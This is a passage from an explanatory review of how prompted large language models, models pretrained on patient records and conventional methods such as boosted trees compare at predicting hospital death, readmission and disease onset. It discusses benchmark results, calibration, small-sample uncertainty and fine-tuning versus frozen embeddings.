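Most of the patients in ClinicRealm come from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, the Boston databases. The others are 485 people with COVID-19 admitted to Tongji Hospital in China early in the pandemic. The models had to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days or, for the Tongji patients, the number of days left in hospital.

The 15 large language models range from GPT-2 to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Five BERT-style models use the older approach of fitting a classifier to a smaller language model's embeddings. The 11 conventional models include boosted trees and several neural networks that take daily measurements in sequence. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the BERT-style models and many of the smaller language models on the outcomes but only prompted the largest ones. The benchmark therefore has no result for a model like GPT-5 after fine-tuning on local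 patients.

| Input | Outcome | Prompted language model | Trained or fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from the first 24 hours | Death in hospital | DeepSeek-R1, 0.908 | GatorTron, 0.880 |
| Discharge summary | Death in hospital | DeepSeek-V3.1, 0.979 | GatorTron, 0.915 |
| Discharge summary | Readmission within 30 days | o3-mini-high, 0.876 | GatorTron, 0.760 |
| Daily measurements | Death in hospital | GPT-4o, 0.860 | AdaCare, 0.943 with 8,750 training patients, 0.800 with ten |

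All scores are AUROCs on Boston patients. GatorTron is a BERT-style model pretrained largely on clinical text, and AdaCare is a neural network designed for hospital measurements. GatorTron's scores on discharge summaries come from the preprint (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024, *ClinicRealm*), which covers fewer models but includes the full tables.

### Forecasting from first-day notes

The notes from the first 24 hours give the cleanest test, because the doctors and nurses who wrote them did not know how the stay would end. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest (0.908), and GPT-5 (0.898) and DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode (0.884) also outscored the fine-tuned GatorTron (0.880).

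GatorTron's pretraining text included notes from MIMIC-III, the database that supplied the test. Zhu and colleagues could not remove the overlap because GatorTron's developers never published which patients they had used. This advantage for GatorTron makes the prompted models' lead more impressive. But Zhu and colleagues also cut the input of every fine-tuned model to 512 tokens (word fragments), or a few hundred words, while the prompted models could take 8,192. The limit applied even to Clinical-Longformer, which can handle 4,096. A day of nursing and medical notes is often much longer than 512 tokens, so some of the gap between the fine-tuned and prompted models may come from how much of the record each one received.

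The test set contained 20 patients who died and 180 who survived, which gives 3,600 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. DeepSeek-R1's AUROC lead of 0.028 over GatorTron amounts to ranking about 100 more of those pairs correctly, which could come from ranking a single patient who died above 100 more survivors. With 20 deaths, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.9 is roughly 0.045. The result is decent evidence that a prompted model can match a fine-tuned BERT-style model on a real forecast, but weak evidence that it is better.

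### Recognising a death in a discharge summary

The highest scores on the Boston patients, up to 0.979, are for predicting death in hospital from the discharge summary. A doctor writes the summary after the stay ends, so the model is classifying a text about a patient who has already died or gone home. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the task retrospective document classification and suggesting that it could stand in for automated coding of records.

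They also deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased" from the notes, which removes the most obvious clue but leaves many others. The summary of a patient who died usually has no follow-up appointments or list of tablets to take home, and it may describe a family meeting or a decision to stop treatment. In the preprint, Gemma-3-4B, a model small enough for a laptop, scored 0.966 on this task but no better than 0.635 when it had to predict death from daily measurements. Since a small model can do the task almost perfectly from the text, the task mostly tests reading comprehension. The predictions would also be no use to a hospital, because discharge summaries are written at the end of a patient's stay.

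Predicting readmission is a real forecast even from a discharge summary, because the patient has not come back yet. Here the gap looks much wider, with 0.876 for OpenAI's o3-mini-high against 0.760 for GatorTron, but the figure needs some caution. Najafi and colleagues got no higher than 0.741 for readmission at the same Boston hospital, and the discharge-narrative result they quote was 0.72. Zhu and colleagues count a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission, so their outcome partly measures mortality, which is easier to predict. The scores also vary strangely between models. In the preprint, DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.976 for death and 0.582 for readmission from the same summaries, possibly because some patients who died are labelled as readmitted, while a model that takes readmission literally would predict that they won't return.

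### Structured records, with thousands of training patients or ten

When trained on all 8,750 training patients, the specialised neural networks clearly outperformed the prompted language models on structured records. For predicting death in hospital, AdaCare scored 0.943 and the three general-purpose recurrent networks all scored above 0.91, while GPT-4o scored 0.860 and GPT-5 scored 0.813. Readmission results in the preprint followed the same pattern, with 0.825 for the best trained network and 0.739 for the best prompted model.

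These mortality scores are also retrospective. The input covers the whole stay up to discharge, including the last measurements before a death, so AdaCare's score of 0.943 does not estimate how well it would warn ward staff of a coming death.

Zhu and colleagues then trained the conventional models on ten patients, five of whom had the outcome. AdaCare's AUROC fell to 0.800, below GPT-4o's 0.860, and most of the others fell much further. The claim that language models suit rare or new diseases, where a hospital has few past cases, rests on this result. The claim is plausible, since ten patients are far too few to learn which of many measurements matter (the prostate study had the same problem with 11 recurrences), and a pretrained model has already learned that low blood pressure is dangerous. But the test set had only 17 deaths, and moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the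 top changes the AUROC by up to 0.059, about the same as GPT-4o's lead of 0.060 over AdaCare.

The label "zero-shot" is also somewhat misleading, because GPT-4o reached 0.860 only when the prompt included example cases. With the same instructions and no examples, it scored 0.762, below the AdaCare model trained on ten patients.

The Tongji data gave the opposite result. CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, scored 0.994 on predicting death after training on ten patients, which left almost no room for a language model to do better. The language models were much worse than most trained models at predicting the number of days left in hospital. Most trained models in the preprint were off by two to four days on average, while GPT-4o was off by about 15 days with a basic prompt and 18 with a longer one. The average stay in that test set was about seven days. The language models could rank sicker patients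 above healthier ones without information about how long Tongji Hospital kept its patients.

### What "conventional model" means in this benchmark

The conventional models in ClinicRealm used raw variables. For the Boston patients, these were 17 physiological measurements, reduced to the last value of each day. The inputs did not include constructed features such as the lowest blood pressure in the past 24 hours or the change in a laboratory value since admission, so the benchmark does not compare language models with expert features.

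This probably explains why the trees did so badly. Fully trained CatBoost scored 0.712 for death in hospital and XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, scored 0.646, both well below a prompted GPT-4o. Boosted trees have done much better in other studies of records from the same hospital, reaching 0.894 on the intensive care task of Brown and colleagues. In *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026), XGBoost reached 0.902 for death in hospital, predicted 24 hours after admission, using counts of each recorded event and the last observed values. The tasks differ, so the scores are not directly comparable. But a tree cannot follow a sequence of days unless someone summarises it first, whereas the neural networks in ClinicRealm learned their own summaries from 8,750 patients.

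Zhu and colleagues looked up the unit and normal range of every measurement in medical guidelines and added them to the language models' longer prompts. A conventional model can learn normal ranges from the data of thousands of patients, but not from ten. The small-sample comparison would have been fairer if the conventional models had received the same help, for example by having each value marked as normal or abnormal.

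### Notes and measurements in one prompt

Although clinicians use both notes and measurements, GPT-5 did worse in ClinicRealm with both than with notes alone. For death in hospital, it scored 0.976 with the discharge summary alone, 0.813 with the measurements alone and 0.920 with both. For readmission, the scores were 0.863, 0.657 and 0.738. Layout also affected how well the models did. A list of measurements worked best when placed before the note, and if the note came first, the measurements had to be rewritten as sentences.

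The drop for mortality is easy to understand, because a summary that practically reveals the outcome can only become less useful when mixed with days of numbers. The drop for readmission is harder to explain. Zhu and colleagues think the extra data dilutes the strongest signals, and they recommend that clinicians choose which items from each source go into the prompt. They did not test a prompt assembled this way.

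Trained models that combined measurements and text avoided the drop in performance but improved little on the measurements alone. A small network that merged AdaCare's representation of the measurements with GatorTron's representation of the text scored 0.956 for mortality, compared with 0.943 for AdaCare alone. For readmission, the best combination scored 0.822, compared with 0.825 for the measurements alone.

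### How clinicians rated the explanations

The prompts asked for reasoning as well as a probability. Five clinicians in internal and critical care medicine rated that reasoning from 1 to 5 on 100 cases, 25 from each of four Boston tasks. For each task, they rated the reasoning of the model with the best predictions.

| Task | Accuracy and safety | Reasoning and completeness | Clarity and usefulness |
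|---|---|---|---|
| Death, from measurements | 3.41 | 4.14 | 4.03 |
| Readmission, from measurements | 3.60 | 4.30 | 4.05 |
| Death, from discharge summary | 4.30 | 4.60 | 4.65 |
| Readmission, from discharge summary | 2.80 | 3.93 | 3.13 |

The explanations were best for the task whose answer was almost stated in the text and worst for predicting readmission from the discharge summary, even though the AUROC there was high, at 0.876. A model can apparently rank patients well while giving reasons that clinicians consider inaccurate, so a doctor who relied on the explanation to decide whether to trust the prediction could be misled.

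The clinicians saw the true outcome beside each explanation, which probably made the reasoning look worse when the prediction was wrong and better when it was right. Each clinician rated 20 cases, for a total of about 100 ratings across 100 cases. That leaves little overlap for measuring agreement between clinicians, although Zhu and colleagues report agreement statistics ranging from fair to substantial.

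The clinicians also marked errors from a fixed list. In 28% of the false alarms, the model had cited a wrong value or a disease the patient did not have, and in 13% it expressed more or less certainty than the evidence justified. Zhu and colleagues conclude that missed cases have a different cause, with the model finding the right risk factors but underestimating their combined weight, though they base this on a single missed case.

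In the error analysis, 16 of the 100 cases had the outcome, and the models flagged 15 of them. They also flagged 60 of the 84 patients who did not have it, so only 20% of the flagged patients had the outcome, compared with 16% of the whole sample.

None of the five clinicians in ClinicRealm made predictions of their own, so it does not compare language models with doctors. *Can general purpose large language models assist pediatricians* (Šimunović, Rezić and colleagues, 2025) does, on infants who might have a serious bacterial infection. The best individual paediatrician caught 74% of the infections and correctly cleared 68% of the other infants. A majority vote of the paediatricians caught 69% and cleared 81%, and the best language models performed about as well as the vote. The study does not show how a model trained on such infants would have done.

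### Whether zero-shot probabilities can be read as risks

Sixty false alarms in 100 cases suggest that the models' probabilities are too high. AUROC cannot reveal this because it measures only ranking. *CURA* (2026), a paper on a method for improving calibration, notes that the great majority of studies of clinical language models focus on ranking, with little attention to whether the predicted risks are right.

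In July 2026, Kuo, Chen and colleagues published *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, which compared XGBoost with GPT-5.3 Instant on unusually well-matched inputs. The records came from intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain at three hospitals. The team trained XGBoost on 1,016 patients, then gave both models the same 18 admission variables for 435 test patients, of whom 86 (about 20%) died. They used GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website. The variables included pupil reflexes, coma scores and the use of drugs to support blood pressure. The team chose them based on earlier clinical models, so they are closer to expert features than ClinicRealm's raw measurements are. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.913, while GPT-5.3 Instant's ranged from 0.861 to 0.874, depending on the prompt.

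Kuo and colleagues did no formal calibration analysis, but their results show that the probabilities were wrong. With the zero-shot prompt, the language model gave about 237 of the 435 patients at least a 50% chance of dying, and about 83 of those patients died. If the model had been calibrated, at least half of them would have died. When the prompt included examples of patients who had died, the number of patients with a predicted risk of 50% or more rose to about 300. The examples raised the predicted risks generally but did not improve the model's ranking of patients.

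The decision thresholds also suggest that the language model overestimated risk. Kuo and colleagues looked for the threshold that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity. For a calibrated model, this threshold is close to the overall frequency of the outcome, here 20%, because patients above that risk look more like those who died than those who survived. XGBoost's best threshold was 16%. The language model's was between 74% and 88%, so a patient to whom it assigned a probability of 86% was at roughly average risk.

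Lee and colleagues measured the calibration of MedJev, a language model with about nine billion weights that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Its average predicted risk of death in hospital was 31%, but 2.6% of patients died. It still ranked patients by risk very well, with an AUROC of 0.926. To calculate expected calibration error, the researchers grouped patients by predicted risk and averaged the gap between predicted and observed frequency, weighted by group size. The error was 0.286 for death and 0.272 for readmission.

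The remedy was Platt scaling, a logistic regression whose only input is the model's own score. It converts the predicted probability p into log-odds, z = log(p/(1 − p)), and computes a new probability, 1/(1 + e^(−(az + b))). The regression fits a and b to data from local patients with known outcomes. Leaving a at 1 and setting b to about −2.8 would turn a prediction of 31% into 2.6%. The shift leaves the AUROC unchanged.

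After recalibration, the error for death fell to 0.007. With only 50 labelled patients it was already about 0.03, but deaths are so rare that a model predicting zero risk for everyone would have an error of 0.026. Fifty patients would include one or two deaths, which is enough to correct the average risk but hardly enough to check the predictions for the sickest patients, who matter most to a ward.

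Fine-tuning on labelled patients doesn't reliably fix poor calibration either. *TRIAGE* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 0.239 for an open model with zero-shot prompts, across several datasets of irregular hospital measurements. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the error of the paper's own system only to 0.180, and a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which training rewards better outputs, reduced it to 0.038. A zero-shot percentage can therefore be used to rank patients, but a hospital should check it against local outcomes before showing it to a clinician as a risk.

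### Comparisons since ClinicRealm

Zhu and colleagues ran their last experiments in September 2025. No one seems to have rerun the benchmark with models from the second half of 2026, but other recent comparisons give some idea of how much the ranking has changed.

In a follow-up involving some of the Vanderbilt researchers, *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of which emergency patients who went home would need admission within nine days. About 1% did. One language model call summarised how ill the patient was, and a second made the prediction, sometimes with similar past cases in the prompt. At Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.746 with three past cases of each outcome and 0.703 without them, while CatBoost scored 0.723. At Vanderbilt, GPT-5 mini scored 0.789 and a logistic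 regression on structured data scored 0.799, a difference that could easily be chance with only 106 returning patients.

That is near parity compared with the gap of more than 0.2 that Brown and colleagues found at Vanderbilt, though the outcome was different and the language model had access to the notes. The Gemini system processed about 17,600 tokens per patient and took over a second, while the conventional models needed about a millisecond. About 24% of Gemini's summaries contained at least one clinical fact that the record did not support. Among 231 returning patients in a shared test set, Gemini alone identified 30 and CatBoost alone identified 38, which suggests that combining them might work better than using either alone. Liu and colleagues did not test calibration.

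Trained models can still far outperform language models on long series of measurements. *TRIAGE* compares GPT-5.1 with GRU-D, a neural network designed for irregular measurements, using AUPRC on a scale of 0 to 100. Zero-shot GPT-5.1 scored 7.0 points lower than GRU-D on one dataset and 47.3 points lower on another.

The October 2026 results of Lee and colleagues suggest that performance depends as much on the outcome being predicted as on the model. MedJev scored slightly higher than XGBoost on death in hospital (0.926 against 0.902) and slightly lower on readmission (0.671 against 0.684), but chance could explain either difference. The result on death may also overstate MedJev's advantage, because Lee and colleagues had adapted it on notes from the same Boston database that supplied the test patients. Without that adaptation, the base model scored 0.899. XGBoost was clearly better at predicting,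 two hours after arrival, whether an emergency patient would be admitted (0.824 against 0.742). Medical text describes at length the physiology that determines how ill a patient is, but admission also depends on a hospital's beds and habits, which a model can learn only from local data.

Lee and colleagues also varied the number of labelled patients available to the conventional models. XGBoost needed about 100 patients to match MedJev on emergency admission at two hours, about 200 on admission judged at triage, and about 1,000 on readmission. On death in hospital, neither conventional model had matched MedJev at 1,000 patients, a sample that would contain only about two dozen deaths.

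## Models pretrained on patient records and their test on heart failure and pancreatic cancer

The largest models in ClinicRealm had learned mainly from general text. A big hospital group can also train a model on the records of its own past patients. Most of these records have no label for the outcome the hospital wants to predict, but a model can still learn from them by filling in missing words or codes. Developers can then fine-tune it on the smaller set of patients with known outcomes. This approach has produced some of the best scores in clinical prediction. It has a clear lead over simpler methods that use only a handful of variables, but a much smaller one over those that use the whole coded record.

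### NYUTron and the notes of one health system

NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, built the best-known early model pretrained on patient records. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*. They collected 7.25 million notes on 387,144 inpatients, about 4.1 billion words, hid 15% of the word fragments, and trained a BERT-style model with 109 million weights to fill them in. They then fine-tuned this model, NYUTron, separately for five tasks, using notes from patients whose outcomes they knew. The test notes came from the months after the training period, as they would in real use. The AUROC for readmission was about 0.84 on notes from the same years as the training data, but 0.80 on the later notes.

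| Task | NYUTron's AUROC | Variables in the comparison model | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.799 | The four in the LACE index | 5.4% |
| Death in hospital | 0.949 | Age, vital signs and laboratory values (12 in all), and department | 7.4% |
| Length of stay | 0.787 | Part of an earlier variable set from Lisbon | 12.3% |
| Denial of the insurance claim | 0.872 | Claim-form items such as age and insurer | 14.7% |

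The fifth task, working out a patient's Charlson comorbidity score from the admission note, had no comparison model that used structured data. In the other four, the comparison model was a set of boosted trees with very few inputs. Najafi and colleagues gave their trees 23,430 columns for readmission, while the trees at NYU had four. The margins in the table therefore reflect both the value of the notes and the small amount of structured data, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

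NYUTron also needed many labelled notes to outperform the trees on LACE variables, and with 100 or 1,000 it was about level with them. Pretraining still greatly reduced the labelling needed. NYUTron reached an AUROC of about 0.75 with 10,000 labelled notes, while the same network without pretraining needed 100,000. The pretraining notes did not have to come from NYU. A University of Florida model, pretrained on that university's clinical notes and general text, did as well as NYUTron once the team had fine-tuned it on all the NYU data. Jiang and colleagues therefore advise hospitals with little computing power to fine-tune a clinical model from elsewhere locally.

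From January to April 2022, the hospitals ran NYUTron on discharge notes as doctors signed them. The predictions did not affect anyone's care, so the trial measured accuracy under live conditions but not benefit to patients. The AUROC was 0.787, close to the retrospective figure. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 led to a readmission, and NYUTron flagged 2,692 of these, or 82%. About 21% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply roughly 13,100 alarms, or 45% of all discharges.

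Six doctors then reviewed 100 of the readmissions that NYUTron had correctly predicted. They judged 39 planned and only 27 preventable. NYUTron had given the planned readmissions an average risk of 82%, against 32% for the unplanned ones, probably because a discharge note often mentions that the patient is due back. If the doctors' sample is typical, about one in 18 of NYUTron's alarms was for a preventable readmission.

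### Lang1 and the case for fine-tuning

The same group has since built a successor, Lang1, described in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Oermann and Chen, 2025). Lang1 is a family of models with 100 million to seven billion weights that generate text, as ChatGPT does, instead of only filling in blanks. The group trained the models from scratch on 80 billion tokens of NYU records and 627 billion tokens of web text, and tested them on the same five tasks using notes from 2024, written after the pretraining data ended.

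Without fine-tuning, none of the models did well on four of the five tasks, where AUROCs ranged from 0.366 to 0.717, but the best zero-shot score for predicting death in hospital was 0.942. After fine-tuning, the one-billion-weight version of Lang1 beat the best zero-shot model on every task, by 1.7% for death and 23.7% for insurance denial. It also beat a 70-billion-weight general model fine-tuned by low-rank adaptation. Lang1's zero-shot scores stayed near or below chance throughout pretraining, even as its scores on reading tests rose.

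ClinicRealm seems to conflict with the NYU result, since its prompted models beat fine-tuned BERT-style models on notes. The two agree on mortality but differ on outcomes such as insurance denial, which depends on what particular insurers accept, so a model has to learn it from local cases, as with emergency admissions in the MedJev tests. The general models in the NYU test were also older, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The team could not read GPT-4o's probabilities, so they asked for ten answers per patient and counted the positive ones. This allows only 11 possible scores, and the many ties lower the AUROC. The main comparisons involve only language models, so they do not show how well a full set of structured features would have performed.

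Pretraining the one-billion-weight model took 64 high-end graphics processors about 30 days, which Jiang and colleagues price at $180,000. They compare this cost to that of a routine upgrade of a large health system's computers. It is far more than a small hospital could afford, and a small hospital would also lack the 180 million notes.

### Models that simulate a patient's future

Besides notes, patient records contain codes for diagnoses, drugs, tests and visits. These codes can be written out as a sequence, and a model can learn to predict the next event in a patient's history as a language model predicts the next word. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*. Many of them work for Epic, which makes record software and pools data from 310 health systems. They trained their Comet models on 115 billion events from 118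 million patients.

Comet predicts by simulating a patient's future. For the woman with heart failure, it might generate 100 possible continuations of her record. If 23 of them contained a new admission within 30 days, her predicted risk would be 23%. Comet can use the same simulations to predict other outcomes, such as how many clinic visits she will need, without fine-tuning.

Waxler and colleagues compared Comet with models trained separately for each of 78 tasks, including logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks. For readmission within 30 days, the largest Comet model had an AUROC of 0.770 and the best task-specific model 0.717. Comet also did better on four of five tasks about flare-ups of chronic disease, such as asthma attacks, and on most outcomes in diabetes. It did worse on every diagnosis among the complications of high cholesterol, and the researchers don't know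 why.

For new diseases in the general population, Comet beat the task-specific models on AUROC for only one disease out of six but on AUPRC for all six. The way it simulates futures may explain the difference. Each disease affected fewer than 1.5% of patients, and the team generated 60 futures per patient. If a patient's true risk is 1%, there is a 55% chance (0.99^60) that none of the 60 futures contains the disease, which gives a predicted risk of zero. At a true risk of 2%, the chance is still 30%. Many patients therefore tie at zero, and Comet cannot rank them, which lowers AUROC. The ties do not affect the patients at the top of the list, whose futures contain the disease several times and who largely determine AUPRC. Waxler and colleagues also suspect that they generated too few futures, and performance on these diseases was particularly sensitive to the number.

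Some of Comet's early predictions may reflect doctors' suspicions rather than early signs of disease. It flagged many patients with cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts weeks before diagnosis, but doctors who suspect cancer order scans and blood tests, and those orders appear in the record. The study does not distinguish between these two explanations.

Sequence models outperform trees mainly when the order and timing of events matter. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) compares a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with boosted trees and logistic regression on the laboratory histories of cancer patients. The transformer did best on six of eight groups of complications, with a lead of up to 0.11 in AUROC for myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow disorders. It only matched logistic regression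 for metastatic disease and kidney disease.

Delphi-2M has 2.2 million weights, far fewer than Comet. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) trained it on data from 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a long-running study of volunteers. The model predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from the age at which each of a person's past diseases first appeared, plus sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol use. Its average AUROC was about 0.76 for a person's next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. Without retraining, it averaged 0.67 on 1.93 million Danes, compared with 0.69 in the matching British test.

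Delphi-2M predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as the scores doctors already use, and predicted death better. It predicted diabetes less well than a single blood test, HbA1c, which measures average blood sugar over recent months. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a pretrained record model and a variable that clinicians chose. The test had an advantage because doctors also use it to diagnose diabetes, and Delphi-2M had no laboratory values.

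Delphi-2M had also learned how the UK Biobank collects its data. Only some participants had linked hospital records, so a hospital diagnosis in someone's history showed that their hospital data was available. The model predicted diseases recorded only in hospitals at rates about ten times higher for people with such a diagnosis. Part of that difference is real illness, but Shmatko and colleagues attribute some of it to the missing data.

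### Record models against fine-tuned language models

Each of these teams tested its own model on its own data. *Disease Risk Prediction Using Structured EHR Data* (Mao, Prasadha and colleagues, 2026) compared models pretrained on patient records, general language models and conventional models on the same patients. The two tasks were predicting heart failure in people with diabetes and predicting a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer.

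The team used two models pretrained on patient records. Med-BERT learned by filling in hidden diagnosis codes in patients' histories, and its second version was trained on data from more than 50 million people. CLMBR learned to predict the next code in a patient's history and was trained on the records of 2.57 million patients at Stanford. The team also fine-tuned several LLaMA models, a Mistral model and Me-LLaMA, a LLaMA model with extra training on medical text. These language models received the same codes as text descriptions. All the inputs in the following table were diagnosis codes.

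| Task and data | Patients | Boosted trees | Best record model | Best fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, hospital records | 60,000 | 0.833 | 0.854 | 0.847 |
| Pancreatic cancer, hospital records | 31,243 | 0.818 | 0.822 | 0.830 |
| Pancreatic cancer, insurance claims | 33,850 | 0.791 | 0.806 | 0.799 |

According to the abstract, the models pretrained on patient records have a small lead on the larger cohorts, but the language models scored higher on the hospital records for pancreatic cancer. The AUROCs of the two kinds of model differ by less than 0.01 in every comparison. Boosted trees score 0.012 to 0.021 below the best model, a real but modest gap for a method that needs no pretraining.

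Mao and colleagues took this table's scores for the conventional models and the models pretrained on patient records from the original Med-BERT paper, which some of them had co-written. The table therefore compares new language-model runs with results from 2021, and nobody retuned the tree models in between. As in the prostate study, the standard deviations leave out the uncertainty from the choice of patients.

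The approaches differ much more clearly in fine-tuning time than in accuracy. Mistral, the fastest language model, took 42 hours, and the 70-billion-weight LLaMA took up to 190. The models pretrained on patient records took less than an hour. On the smallest cohort, Med-BERT and CLMBR finished in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while the large LLaMA needed 18 hours with diagnoses, drugs and procedures and 110 hours on four processors with every available code. The language models' times are for low-rank adaptation, and full fine-tuning would take longer. A hospital that refits its model every few months as its patients and coding change would need this time for each refit.

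### When AUROC and AUPRC disagree

The smallest cohort comes from EHRSHOT, a public set of Stanford records, and contains 3,810 patients, 199 of whom (5.2%) developed pancreatic cancer. These records are much richer than those in the other cohorts, with an average of about 2,800 codes per patient, and the team could add laboratory values, vital signs and observations to the diagnoses. They also tried a way of using language models that needs less computation, in which they turned each patient's record into an embedding without fine-tuning and trained a small classifier on the result.

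| Model | Input | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Diagnoses | 0.752 | 0.276 |
| Med-BERT, second version | Diagnoses | 0.853 | 0.559 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, fine-tuned | Diagnoses | 0.861 | 0.411 |
| Boosted trees | All codes | 0.903 | 0.520 |
| CLMBR | All codes | 0.829 | 0.483 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, fine-tuned | All codes | 0.847 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3 embeddings, small neural network | All codes | 0.908 | 0.647 |
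| GPT-OSS-20B embeddings, logistic regression | All codes | 0.884 | 0.661 |

With diagnoses alone, LLaMA has a slightly higher AUROC than Med-BERT but a much lower AUPRC. This can happen because false positives at the top of the ranking lower AUPRC far more than AUROC. Suppose a model ranks 100 of the cohort's 3,611 patients without cancer above every patient with cancer. These errors reverse at most 100 of each cancer patient's 3,611 comparisons, so they lower the AUROC by no more than 0.028. But the first 100 patients flagged are all false positives, and by the time the model has found 100 cancers, at least half of the patients it has flagged don't have cancer.

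For pancreatic cancer, a model's highest-risk predictions matter most, because a hospital can offer scans to only a few patients at a time. The models' AUPRCs can be compared here because all were tested on the same patients, and so at the same prevalence. Med-BERT, using only diagnosis codes, had a slightly higher AUPRC than boosted trees using the entire record, although its AUROC was 0.05 lower.

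Adding the other codes raised the trees' AUROC from 0.752 to 0.903. Pancreatic cancer can block the bile duct and disturb liver tests, so laboratory values should be informative. An order for an unusual test may be informative too, for the same reason as in the Comet study. The fine-tuned language models gained far less from the extra codes, and some got worse. The large LLaMA's AUROC fell from 0.861 to 0.847, although its AUPRC rose from 0.411 to 0.466. The AUROC of a smaller LLaMA with eight billion weights fell from 0.812 to 0.760. Me-LLaMA, which had extra medical training, rose from 0.845 to 0.866, still well below the trees. Longer text may have made it harder for the general models to find the relevant information, while a tree can ignore thousands of useless columns.

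### How much 199 cancers can settle

Mao and colleagues conclude that embeddings with a simple classifier beat both the models pretrained on patient records and the fine-tuned language models. Their reported scores support this, but the fairest comparison is with boosted trees on the same codes, where the embeddings lead by only 0.005 in AUROC. That lead is smaller than the standard error, which would be about 0.015 for an AUROC near 0.90 even if all 199 cancers had been in the test set. Some of the 199 had to be used for training, so the actual error is larger. The lead in AUPRC, 0.647 or 0.661 against 0.520, is large enough to take more seriously.

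The number of methods tried is another problem. The embedding results cover 13 combinations of model and text format, each with two classifiers, and the team also tried tree-based classifiers, prompts with and without instructions, and an XML format. The best of 26 equally good methods would score about two standard deviations above their average by luck alone, or somewhat less here because they all share the same patients. Luck would also explain why the best method changes with the measure. Qwen3 with a small neural network had the best AUROC, but GPT-OSS with logistic regression had the best AUPRC and a lower AUROC than the trees. A hospital that used the winning method should expect a lower score than the published one.

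Converting between coding systems also limited the record models. Med-BERT can use only codes that were in its pretraining data, and the team could convert 90% of the drug codes and 82% of the diagnosis codes but only 10% of the procedure codes. None of the models used a set of variables that specialists had chosen for pancreatic cancer, so the tree models trained on raw codes are the study's closest substitute for a model with expert features.

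### General text embeddings on 15 tasks

A larger study of the same idea supports using embeddings, but not the claim that they outperform tree-based models. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, tested embeddings on all 15 EHRSHOT tasks, which include predicting readmission, abnormal laboratory results, new diagnoses and chest X-ray findings. They wrote out each record as a list with one line per code, keeping only the latest occurrence of each. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model with eight billion weights, turned the list into 4,096 numbers, and a logistic regression used these to make the prediction.

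| Method | Average AUROC on EHRSHOT | Average AUROC on UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| CLMBR | 0.769 | 0.736 |
| Qwen3 embeddings | 0.769 | 0.751 |
| Boosted trees on counts | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3 and CLMBR embeddings together | 0.788 | – |

Qwen3, a general model that had never trained on this hospital's records, thus matched CLMBR, which had trained on millions of the hospital's patients. Qwen3 was significantly better on three tasks and CLMBR on two, with no significant difference on the other ten. Combining the two models gave the highest score, so each seems to capture something that the other misses.

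The trees used counts of each code, grouped by how long ago it appeared, and laboratory values in ten bands. They also used parent categories from medical classifications, the same kind of expert knowledge that Najafi and colleagues gave their readmission model. The trees scored slightly higher overall and had a larger lead on new diagnoses, the group that includes pancreatic cancer (0.758 against 0.714). This is hard to reconcile with the large AUPRC gain in the study by Mao and colleagues, though the test data for pancreatic cancer had only 56 positive cases and the tasks were set up differently.

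The order reverses when few patients are labelled. With eight patients who had the outcome and eight who did not, the embeddings were significantly better than the trees on eight tasks and worse on none. With 64 of each, they were better on one task and worse on two. Pretraining mostly reduces the number of labelled patients needed, so a hospital that already has several thousand may not need it.

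The UK Biobank test used 387,464 people and 25 tasks, most of them predicting the first appearance of a disease. The embeddings had an AUROC 0.015 higher than CLMBR's. The British records contained 50,702 codes, and after about two weeks of work the team could translate only 16% of them into codes that CLMBR recognises, whereas a text model needs only a code's description. When Hegselmann and colleagues restricted Qwen3 to the same 16%, its score fell from 0.751 to 0.743, so about half its lead came from having more of the record. The trees did worst, perhaps because many of the diseases were very rare and the British data contained no laboratory values.

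Qwen3 took almost 22 hours to encode the EHRSHOT records, while CLMBR took six minutes on the same eight processors. Qwen3 was slower partly because it encoded each record again for every task, with instructions for that task.

### Why a frozen encoder can beat fine-tuning

Both studies found that a frozen encoder, a language model whose weights are kept fixed, did better with a small classifier on top than the same sort of model did after fine-tuning. Hegselmann and colleagues tested this most directly. With 128 patients who had the outcome and 128 who did not, the frozen model had an average AUROC of 0.733, compared with 0.717 for the fine-tuned version of the same model and 0.719 for a related model fine-tuned to answer yes or no. The confidence intervals overlap widely, but fine-tuning brought no improvement despite the extra computation. With eight patients of each kind, the fine-tuned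 encoder scored 0.573, not far above chance.

Fewer adjustable weights explain much of this. Logistic regression on a Qwen3 embedding has 4,096 weights, and a penalty keeps them small. Low-rank adaptation of the LLaMA models in the pancreatic cancer study adjusted between 13 million and 65 million. With so few cancers, a model with that many adjustable weights can easily fit the training patients without learning anything that carries over to new ones, as in the prostate study. Logistic regression with a given penalty also has a single best solution, so repeated fits give the same answer, while the AUROC of the fine-tuned eight-billion-weight LLaMA varied by about 0.05 between runs on the full record.

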